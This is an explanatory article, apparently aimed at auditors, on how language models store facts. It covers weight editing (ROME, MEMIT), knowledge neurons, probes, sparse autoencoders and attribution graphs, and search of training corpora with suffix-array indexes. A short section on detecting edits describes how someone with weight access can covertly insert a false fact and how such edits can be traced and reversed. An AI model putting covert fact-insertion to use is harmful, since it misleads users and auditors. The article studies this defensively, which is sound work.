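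That last comparison puts tracing at a slight disadvantage, because if edits succeed almost everywhere except in the last layer, there is little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

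They suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A similar problem arises with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests edits to these heads, though it studies a model's general truthfulness, not single facts. At five of 24 randomly chosen heads, the best available edit to that head alone produced the desired behaviour about as well as possible. None of the five stood out when researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. Since several unrelated heads worked equally well, a successful edit at one of them couldn't show that truthfulness was located there.

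So changing an answer by altering a component shows only that the component can affect the answer, not that it stores the fact or that no other component does. Suppose an edit to layer 6 changes a model's answer about where Oasis first played from the Boardwalk to the Haçienda, another Manchester club. The original link to the Boardwalk could be in layer 17, or spread over ten layers. An auditor who reported that layer 6 "contains" the fact, or that the fact had gone, would be claiming more than the experiment showed.

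Defenders of localisation can reply that it still narrows the search, and Hase and colleagues largely agree. Tracing highlighted the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. They also think that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, which is worth knowing even if it isn't the best place to edit. However, they note that nobody had checked the last subject token's advantage fact by fact, and the choice of layer had failed that kind of check. Their results come from short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so larger models could differ.

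Localisation methods can also disagree. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) notes that researchers have variously described lower, middle and final layers as crucial for storing facts. It compared four methods on models fine-tuned to classify text, and their results did not always agree. Checking a method properly requires a case where the true location is known. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a pair of benchmarks from 2024 that try to provide this for memorised passages. One has a known correct location, and the other tests what happens when researchers remove the parts a method has found. It reports that the methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. Localisation is therefore a reasonable way to choose where to look first, as long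 as the auditor also tests other places.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that between two and five "knowledge neurons" account for a fact, which is a much finer localisation than a layer. A neuron here is one key–value pair in a feed-forward layer, and its activation is how strongly the input matches the key. A neuron's score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall without that neuron. The method calculates the score by raising the neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal level and adding up the resulting changes in probability.

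Niu, Liu and colleagues applied this method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used BERT, an older Google model, and 1,000 pairs of sentences that tested whether "this", "that", "these" or "those" agreed with a noun. They found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. When they set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "several" became less likely, but so did "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but can also come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seemed to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

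Finding grammar with the same method doesn't by itself show that facts are absent, since the same layers could hold both. The neurons' weak influence is a more serious problem. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues cite tests on facts by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Meng and colleagues had also found the method weak. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit.

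The small number of neurons also results partly from the procedure. Niu and colleagues followed the original method and adjusted a cut-off until two to five neurons remained. An auditor who reads that three neurons hold a fact should ask how many neurons the method could have returned, and whether changing those three changes the model's answer.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "knowledge", because they apply the word only to what holds up across equivalent statements. That standard is too strict for an audit of leaks, but reasonable for testing a claim that a fact has been corrected.

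### Whether an edit carries over to implied facts

Correcting a fact should also change the answers that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that the American engineer Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, it should also say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Yao and colleagues call this portability. Niu and colleagues report that, in Yao and colleagues' tests, editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of simple rewordings.

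Niu and colleagues added tests that use reversed statements and synonyms. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". In both GPT-2 XL and the newer Llama 2, ROME edits passed these tests much less often than they produced the edited answer.

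The reversal failures are weaker evidence against editing than the synonym failures, because the reversal curse also affects facts learned in ordinary training. Meng and colleagues state that ROME edits one direction at a time. But if the toothache edit had changed the fact itself, the model should treat "tooth pain" the same way.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that standard tests also lack negative examples. A model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital could pass the usual tests by saying "Rome" whenever "capital" and "Canada" occur together, but it would also complete "The capital of Canada is not" with "Rome". The paper added negated statements and fact-checking questions and found that even leading methods often owed their reported success to such shortcuts. An auditor checking a corrected fact should therefore try negated statements and ask about the fact's consequences,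 as well as testing whether the model rejects the old answer.

### What happens to the old fact

If edits mostly change how the model responds to certain wordings, the old fact may still be in the weights. Holmov and colleagues tested this by trying to undo edits without being told what they were about. They trained a single mask, a list of weights to set to zero in an edited layer, on 3,000 different edits. They then tried it on 1,700 edits not used in training.

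Without the mask, the edited models almost never ranked the original answer above the new one. With it, they did so for 68–82% of the unseen ROME and MEMIT edits, across three models with up to 7 billion weights. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues explain this by tracking what each layer contributes to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer's signal about 35 times stronger than normal. Attention in later layers then gives this signal too much weight, while the later feed-forward layers change little. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it, which would also explain why related answers often stay the same.

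Some of the recovered answers may not be memories of the particular facts. The 3,000 training facts had only 236 different true answers, and the test facts covered the same ten relations, so the mask might partly restore a general preference for common answers. Still, the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit in 60–78% of the unseen cases, which is hard to explain by such a preference alone.

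Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered pre-edit answers without changing the weights. They tested edits made with MEMIT and four newer methods (AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME). They trained a prefix of 16 artificial token representations on 1,000 edited facts and put it in front of questions about 1,000 others. On average, this restored the model's original top prediction in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text. Anyone could type the ordinary-text prefix into a chatbot, but finding it requires access to the model's internals and a set of facts whose original answers are known.

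The same artificial prefixes also helped unedited models. When a language model marked the answers, average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues suggest that the prefix may help models retrieve facts that ordinary prompts miss. Some of the improvement probably comes from the prefix teaching models to answer immediately, which would help most under a stricter rule that required the continuation to begin with the expected answer. Under that rule, accuracy rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%.

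Baser and colleagues also warn that recovering an old answer doesn't show that the fact has survived intact in any particular part of the model. This hardly matters for an audit of leaks, because if a prefix makes the model give a private address again, the edit has failed wherever the address was stored.

### Detecting an edit

Editing also makes it harder to trace an answer to its source. Someone with access to the weights can insert a false fact that appears in no training document. An auditor who searched the corpus and found nothing could then wrongly conclude that the model had guessed.

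An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original weights can subtract them from the edited weights. In the two-dimensional example, the difference has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), which shows the targeted key and the change to its output. Without such a copy, the edited weights may still be enough. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the inserted answer from the edited weights alone, without the editing prompt, with up to 99% accuracy. They also reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about them, and showed that their reversal method can help distinguish edited weights from unedited ones.

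These are best-case figures. As Baser and colleagues describe it, the method relies on the edit being concentrated in the strongest directions of the changed matrix, which is plausible for an update like ROME's. Inserting the same fact by fine-tuning the whole model might leave a much fainter trace.

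## Reading facts from a model's internal activity

An auditor can also try to read a fact from the model's activations rather than its weights. This is most useful when the model answers wrongly or refuses to answer, because the activations may contain information that does not appear in its answer.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, which somebody first has to train on examples. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the activations show which sport an athlete plays. The auditor runs the model on several hundred athletes' names, saves the activations at one layer on the last token of each name, and labels each set with the athlete's sport. A linear probe for baseball then computes

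p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for baseball players and close to 0 for everyone else. The language model itself doesn't change. With only two activations, w = (2, −1) and b = 0, a name with activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 2.5, which gives p = 0.92. A name with activations (0.5, 2) would score −1, which gives p = 0.27. The auditor then tries the probe on athletes it has not seen.

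A probe is trained on the right answers, so it may have learned them itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random labels.

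| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but more than 21 points better at memorising random labels, so its advantage at the real task may have nothing to do with ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, which shows that high accuracy means little without a control.

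*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to this control because real parts of speech don't behave like random labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot does badly on this measure even if its accuracy is high.

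Researchers still use this idea, but they now design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written-out reasoning, will help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

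With facts about people, it is easy to rule out that a probe memorised the answers, by testing it only on athletes who were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise random labels because the same words occurred in both training and testing. It is harder to rule out that the probe relies on hints in the names. An auditor should therefore also probe the numbers that represent the name before the first layer, and count only the improvement in accuracy at later layers as evidence that the model retrieved information about the athlete.

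### Facts that the model never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, score every answer using the model, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

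An "external" score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An "internal" score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

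Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, performers' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The internal score came from a linear probe that estimated whether an answer was right. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, and kept the test facts out of its training so that it could not have learned them there.

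One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma confused the two.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
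| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although Gemma never produced one of the correct answers, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. But the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so an auditor who used it to judge each answer separately, with a 50% cut-off, would have rejected all six.

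On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the correct answer. Some of those cases may be luck, particularly where there were few different wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that one mislabelled answer can change the result for a question.

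Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suspect that the right prompt could bring out much of this hidden knowledge. They also consider it an open question how reliably internal measures show that a model encodes a fact. *Inside-Out* does not rule out their suspicion about prompts, because its definition of knowledge covers every way of asking a question but its experiment used only one wording per question, to save computing time. Giving the models a passage of context for the same facts would show how many of those facts a prompt can bring out.

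If only a probe can find a private fact, an outsider who can only chat with the model probably can't get it, but if a better prompt would reveal the fact, the outsider can get it by trying enough prompts.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

A probe can show that a fact is present at some layer but not how it got there. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to fully explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

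They chose names because neither half is enough. "Jordan" could be anyone, and so could "Michael", so the model has to combine the tokens before it can look up the sport. They found that this happens in three stages (the layers are numbered from 0):

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a simple sum of one list of numbers for the first name and another for the surname.
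2. The feed-forward networks in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

The Google DeepMind team checked these stages by removing everything else. Replacing the model from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that one head's weights lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Removing the text before the name made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whenever the name appears, whatever the question. With all the simplifications combined, five feed-forward layers still mapped names to sports with 86% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing among three sports.

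This broadly agrees with causal tracing, which suggests that feed-forward layers retrieve facts at the end of the subject's name. The last stage may be more complicated than the list implies. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the correct answer and that the model adds their contributions together. Nanda and colleagues also note that the heads which extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt is about something else. Finding a fact in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model used it to answer. Testing that requires changing the part of the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the answer changes.

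The five feed-forward layers were what the team really wanted to understand, and there they mostly failed. The layers must do more than add up evidence from each name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but if "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" each simply added points for basketball, an unknown Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan would have to score highly as well. The layers need something like a logical AND. A single neuron can compute one:

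output = max(0, [first name is Michael] + [surname is Jordan] − 1)

Each bracket equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so the output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Duncan.

Google DeepMind's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons independently recognise names, each responding to many of them, and that the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan supply everything the model knows about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. The team found nine such facts and disabled the neurons one at a time. Knowing which neurons mattered for one fact barely helped predict which mattered for another, except for two facts whose answers were both years. Cutting the connections between the five layers also harmed the model's performance, which should not have happened if every neuron worked directly from the names.

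The team next hypothesized that the early layers scramble each name into a distinct pattern, as a hash function does in computing, and that later layers look the pattern up. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the scrambling layers and then improve suddenly. Its accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers also responded more strongly to famous names than to unknown ones from the start, although pure scrambling would treat all names alike. Yet they did break up the simple sum of the two names, as the hypothesis predicted. The team concluded that the hypothesis was false in its strict form but perhaps partly true, and found the weaker version very hard to refute.

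One neuron in layer 5 did look meaningful. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, and disabling it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. But it also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping", so an auditor would have been wrong to label it simply "baseball".

Nanda and colleagues think that the lookup may have no meaningful steps to find. A model that has learned a rule, such as how to add two numbers, has to compute intermediate results that researchers can search for. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each pairing. Halfway through the lookup, the model may have only the names and a rough version of the answer. The five layers would then act as a table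 with one entry per athlete, spread over tens of thousands of neurons.

They offer this as an argument for why they failed and don't claim to have proved it. They gave up after six or seven months of full-time work and say that other approaches could succeed. They also studied only 1,500 facts, while each of the five layers has about 10,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit the data. One way round this is to build a network that stores chosen facts instead of analysing one that has already been trained. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) give a recipe for building such feed-forward networks in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, though they too write that how ordinary models store facts is still unclear.

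### More features than dimensions

Part of the difficulty is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "plays baseball", and a dimension is one number in the list of activations.

Two activations can represent three features if each feature has its own direction. On a clock face, for example, an arrow from the centre to 12 could stand for baseball, one to 4 for basketball and one to 8 for football. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow. A negative reading counts as "absent".

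| Features present | Activations | Baseball reading | Basketball reading | Football reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Basketball | (0.87, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Baseball and basketball | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one sport is present, less well with two, and not at all with three. The scheme suits facts because a model rarely needs to represent the sports of two athletes on the same token. But a single activation may not identify the sport, since the second activation is −0.5 for basketball and would also be −0.5 for football. Nanda and colleagues guess that large models hold more facts than they have neurons. If so, there could not be one neuron for each fact.

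Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the arrows. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of directions from a large dictionary:

z = max(0, E h + c) and ĥ = D z

The columns of D are the directions, z gives the strength of each, and E and c are numbers set in training. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total of z, so that only a few directions are active at once. An ideal autoencoder trained on the clock face would find the three arrows. One trained on a real model may find many thousands of directions, and people or other models then name each one by reading the texts that activate it.

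By mid-2024, researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The survey also describes flaws in autoencoders: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. Two auditors examining the same model could therefore list different features.

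Nanda and colleagues had not tried autoencoders, but doubted that they would explain the lookup. They expected features such as "first name is Michael" and "plays basketball", and possibly one for Michael Jordan himself if the dictionary were extremely large. Those features would describe the inputs and outputs of the five layers, but not how the weights turn one into the other. Similarly, a feature that responds to Oasis would show that the model recognises the band, but not that it holds the venue of the band's first gig.

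### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended this approach to the steps between features. They trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate a model's feed-forward networks using features that people can interpret. According to Goodfire, a company that replicated the work, the transcoder takes the input to each layer's feed-forward network and predicts the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the real networks with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of other features and, finally, the score of the answer.

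The transcoder imitates the original network imperfectly, so to study a real answer, researchers add back the difference between the two outputs. The result then matches the original model, but the added part's contribution remains unexplained.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to *Seven Mental*, a set of online notes on the research, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the researchers confirmed their findings by suppressing or adding features. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than simply recalling a link between Dallas and Austin. It does not show how the weights connect Dallas with Texas, which is the same kind of lookup that Nanda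 and colleagues could not explain.

The work on invented answers is more directly useful for an audit. According to the same notes, the model declines to answer by default, and a "known entity" feature switches this default off when the model recognises a name. TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, an interview with one of the researchers, describes recognition and recall as separate circuits. If the name Oasis activates the first circuit but the second retrieves no venue, the model may make one up. An active "known entity" feature is therefore evidence that the model recognises the name, but not that it knows any particular fact about it.

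These graphs explain only part of what a model does. *Seven Mental* reports that they gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. In Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest replacement model's top prediction matches the original's on 50% of prompts. Neither figure measures the share of a model's facts that the method can account for, because the first counts explanations that people found satisfying and the second counts matching outputs. Neuronpedia has since published replications by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. But in 2026 Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems, and write that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the safety problems that motivate them.

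### How much the weights can hold

It may be possible to estimate how many facts would fit in a model even if nobody can list them. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much information about the people described the models could reproduce. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, provided that training repeated each fact often enough. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

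The two estimates measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could give back as answers. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much of the strings the models retained. Their figure is unsurprisingly higher, because memorising a string doesn't require a model to connect a person with a birthplace or to answer a question about either. Both estimates describe how much a model can store under favourable conditions, whereas a model trained on the web also has to use its weights for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it can do.

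For a model with 80 billion parameters, such as Yandex's, 2 bits per parameter comes to 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes, and 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 36 gigabytes. The estimated 70 terabytes of training text is about 3,500 times the lower figure and 1,900 times the higher one. Both ratios are much larger than the ratio of the text to the full size of the weights. Ordinary compression makes text only several times smaller, so it could not fit a full copy into the weights.

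The weights still have room for many individual facts. Choosing one venue out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so 160 billion bits would be enough for 16 billion such choices if storing the names took no space. An auditor therefore can't tell from the total whether the Boardwalk is among them.

Methods for reading activations can test whether a model holds a particular fact, but the auditor has to specify what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a chosen relation, such as athletes and their sports. The ranking test in *Inside-Out* needs a set of candidate answers that includes the right one. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt. A sparse autoencoder finds features that nobody specified in advance, but a feature for a person's name doesn't list what the model holds about that person. To check whether a model has stored private addresses, an auditor has to supply the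 names and, for a ranking test, the addresses as well.

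## Exact search of the training text: how it works and what it costs

An auditor who has the training text can look for a fact there without running the model. The auditor supplies a string, such as "first gig at the Boardwalk", and a program finds every place where it occurs. The program could do this as a text editor does, by reading the text from beginning to end. Yandex's corpus was about 70 terabytes by the estimate given earlier, so a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes a second would need about 16 hours to read it. One pass can check many strings, but checking another string afterwards, such as "debut at the Boardwalk", would take another 16 hours.

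An index makes these scans unnecessary. A program spends a long time sorting the corpus once, and every later search uses the sorted order, as people use alphabetical order to find a name in a phone book.

### Sorting every position in the corpus

The basic index for this purpose is the suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text, so a corpus has as many suffixes as tokens. Take a corpus of six tokens, "the club the band the club", and number the positions from 0. In alphabetical order, the suffixes are:

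| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 3 | band the club |
| 5 | club |
| 1 | club the band the club |
| 2 | the band the club |
| 4 | the club |
| 0 | the club the band the club |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, 0. Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. Those that begin with "the club" are the last two, so the phrase occurs twice, starting at positions 4 and 0 of the text.

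The program finds those places by binary search. It compares the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. A list of N entries takes about log₂ N steps. The 17.5 trillion tokens of Yandex's first training stage would take about 44 steps, because 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion, and doubling the corpus would add one more step.

If the count is zero, the string occurs nowhere in the indexed text. The fact may still be there in other words.

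### Infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with a total of 5 trillion tokens. Their index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a pointer. Indexing RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory.

The index is too big for memory, so it stays on disk, and search speed depends mostly on the number of disk reads. Each step of the binary search takes two reads, one for the entry in the list and one for the text it points to. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a blog post on the project, gives a figure of about 80 reads per lookup, one after another. To save time, the program fetches entries before it needs them, since the next three steps can lead to only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries.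 Counting a phrase in RedPajama took about 20 milliseconds on average, even for phrases a thousand tokens long.

Building the index requires the text to be in memory, so Liu and colleagues split large corpora into parts, index each part and add up the counts. A developer who removes every document that mentions the Boardwalk can index just those documents and subtract their counts from the total, without indexing the rest again.

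An index of Yandex's 17.5 trillion tokens would take up 122.5 terabytes at seven bytes per token. That is probably too low, because two of the seven bytes identify the token. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and many recent models have larger vocabularies. Using three bytes to identify each token would bring the total to 140 terabytes. One machine would take about 25 days to build the index at the speed Liu and colleagues reached on RedPajama.

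A newer system, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), needs only one disk read for an exact lookup. It keeps a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory and uses it to find the right block of the full list on disk. Its searches are about 33 times faster than infini-gram's. Compression reduced its index of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus, from 56.0 to 21.6 terabytes.

### A smaller index with slower retrieval

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, saved much more space by using an FM-index, which biologists often use to search DNA sequences. Vu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, had already built this kind of index for the public part of the training text of OPT, an older model from Meta. That text came to about 675 gigabytes after they removed duplicates. Xu and colleagues indexed almost 70 times as much.

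An FM-index records which token comes just before each suffix, and does not store the original text or the full suffix array. The table shows this for the six-token corpus, with an end marker that sorts before every word.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Token before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | (end marker) | club |
| 1 | 3 | band the club | the |
| 2 | 5 | club | the |
| 3 | 1 | club the band the club | the |
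| 4 | 2 | the band the club | club |
| 5 | 4 | the club | band |
| 6 | 0 | the club the band the club | (end marker) |

The program searches for a phrase backwards. To count "the club", it starts with "club", which begins the suffixes in rows 2 and 3. It then needs the rows that begin with "the" followed by "club". Each "the" in the last column corresponds to one of the suffixes that begin with "the", and both sets are in the same order. The program can therefore calculate the new range from counts alone:

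first row = tokens that sort before "the" + uses of "the" in the last column above row 2 = 4 + 1 = 5

row after the last = tokens that sort before "the" + uses of "the" in the last column down to row 3 = 4 + 3 = 7

The matching rows are 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice, as before. The program found this count from the last column and some running totals, without needing the suffixes themselves.

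Infini-gram mini applies this to characters rather than tokens. It compresses the last column by giving common characters short codes, and it keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. If a search needs a missing entry, the program steps backwards through the text until it reaches one it kept. The whole index is 44% of the size of the text.

Xu and colleagues describe infini-gram mini's index as 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix-array index, but that assumes the ordinary index is about six times as large as the text. The saving is smaller compared with infini-gram, which stores tokens. DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, has 4.34 trillion tokens, so infini-gram's index should take up about 30 terabytes, while infini-gram mini's takes up 7.5, about a quarter as much.

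Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 terabytes of memory. They calculate that 75 such machines could have finished in 19 hours. By the same proportions, indexing Yandex's 70 terabytes would take one such machine about 76 days and produce an index of 31 terabytes.

The smaller index is slower to search. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds in one monthly collection of web pages and 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline. Infini-gram retrieves text in milliseconds, but the smaller index took up to 4.5 seconds to retrieve 3,000 characters of a document, because the program has to rebuild the text character by character.

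A more serious drawback for auditing facts is that infini-gram mini can't practically search for two strings that occur near each other. A sentence about the first Oasis gig may have any number of words between "Oasis" and "Boardwalk". Infini-gram can search for the two names near each other, but an auditor using infini-gram mini has to guess an exact string of consecutive words from the sentence.

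### Test questions in the training text

Xu and colleagues used their index to look for questions from 24 common tests of language models. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at each word, and calculated

η = pieces that occur in the corpus / all pieces

They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%. When they searched DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, were dirty. So were 32.6% of the questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, but only 0.2% of those from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

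The highest figure, 40.1%, was for SQuAD, a reading test. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages that accompany the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding them on the web doesn't show that the questions or answers leaked.

They also used a language model to sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, the correct answer appeared alongside the question in the test's own format in 82.6% of dirty cases, and the answer was missing in 10.9%. Another 1% were coincidences, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" appearing among unrelated lines of dialogue.

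In web pages collected in January 2025, the answer was missing in 30.2% of dirty cases. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) traces most of the GSM8K matches in that collection to a dataset that reused the questions with deliberately wrong answers, to test whether models could spot mistakes. A model trained on those pages would have seen the questions but not the correct answers. An auditor searching for a fact faces the same problem, because a page can match the search and still state something false.

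These percentages are probably too low for the corpora they describe, because the search misses questions with small changes in wording or capitalization. They also don't measure how much any model's score benefited.

### OLMoTrace

These systems require the auditor to decide what to search for. OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead and finds the parts of it that occur word for word in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, built it at Ai2, a research institute that publishes the full training text of its OLMo models. It works in five steps:

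1. It finds the maximal matching spans, which are the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training text. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the spans with the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages that come from the same document.
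5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that favours documents sharing distinctive words with the user's question and the model's answer. It then marks each document as having high, medium or low relevance.

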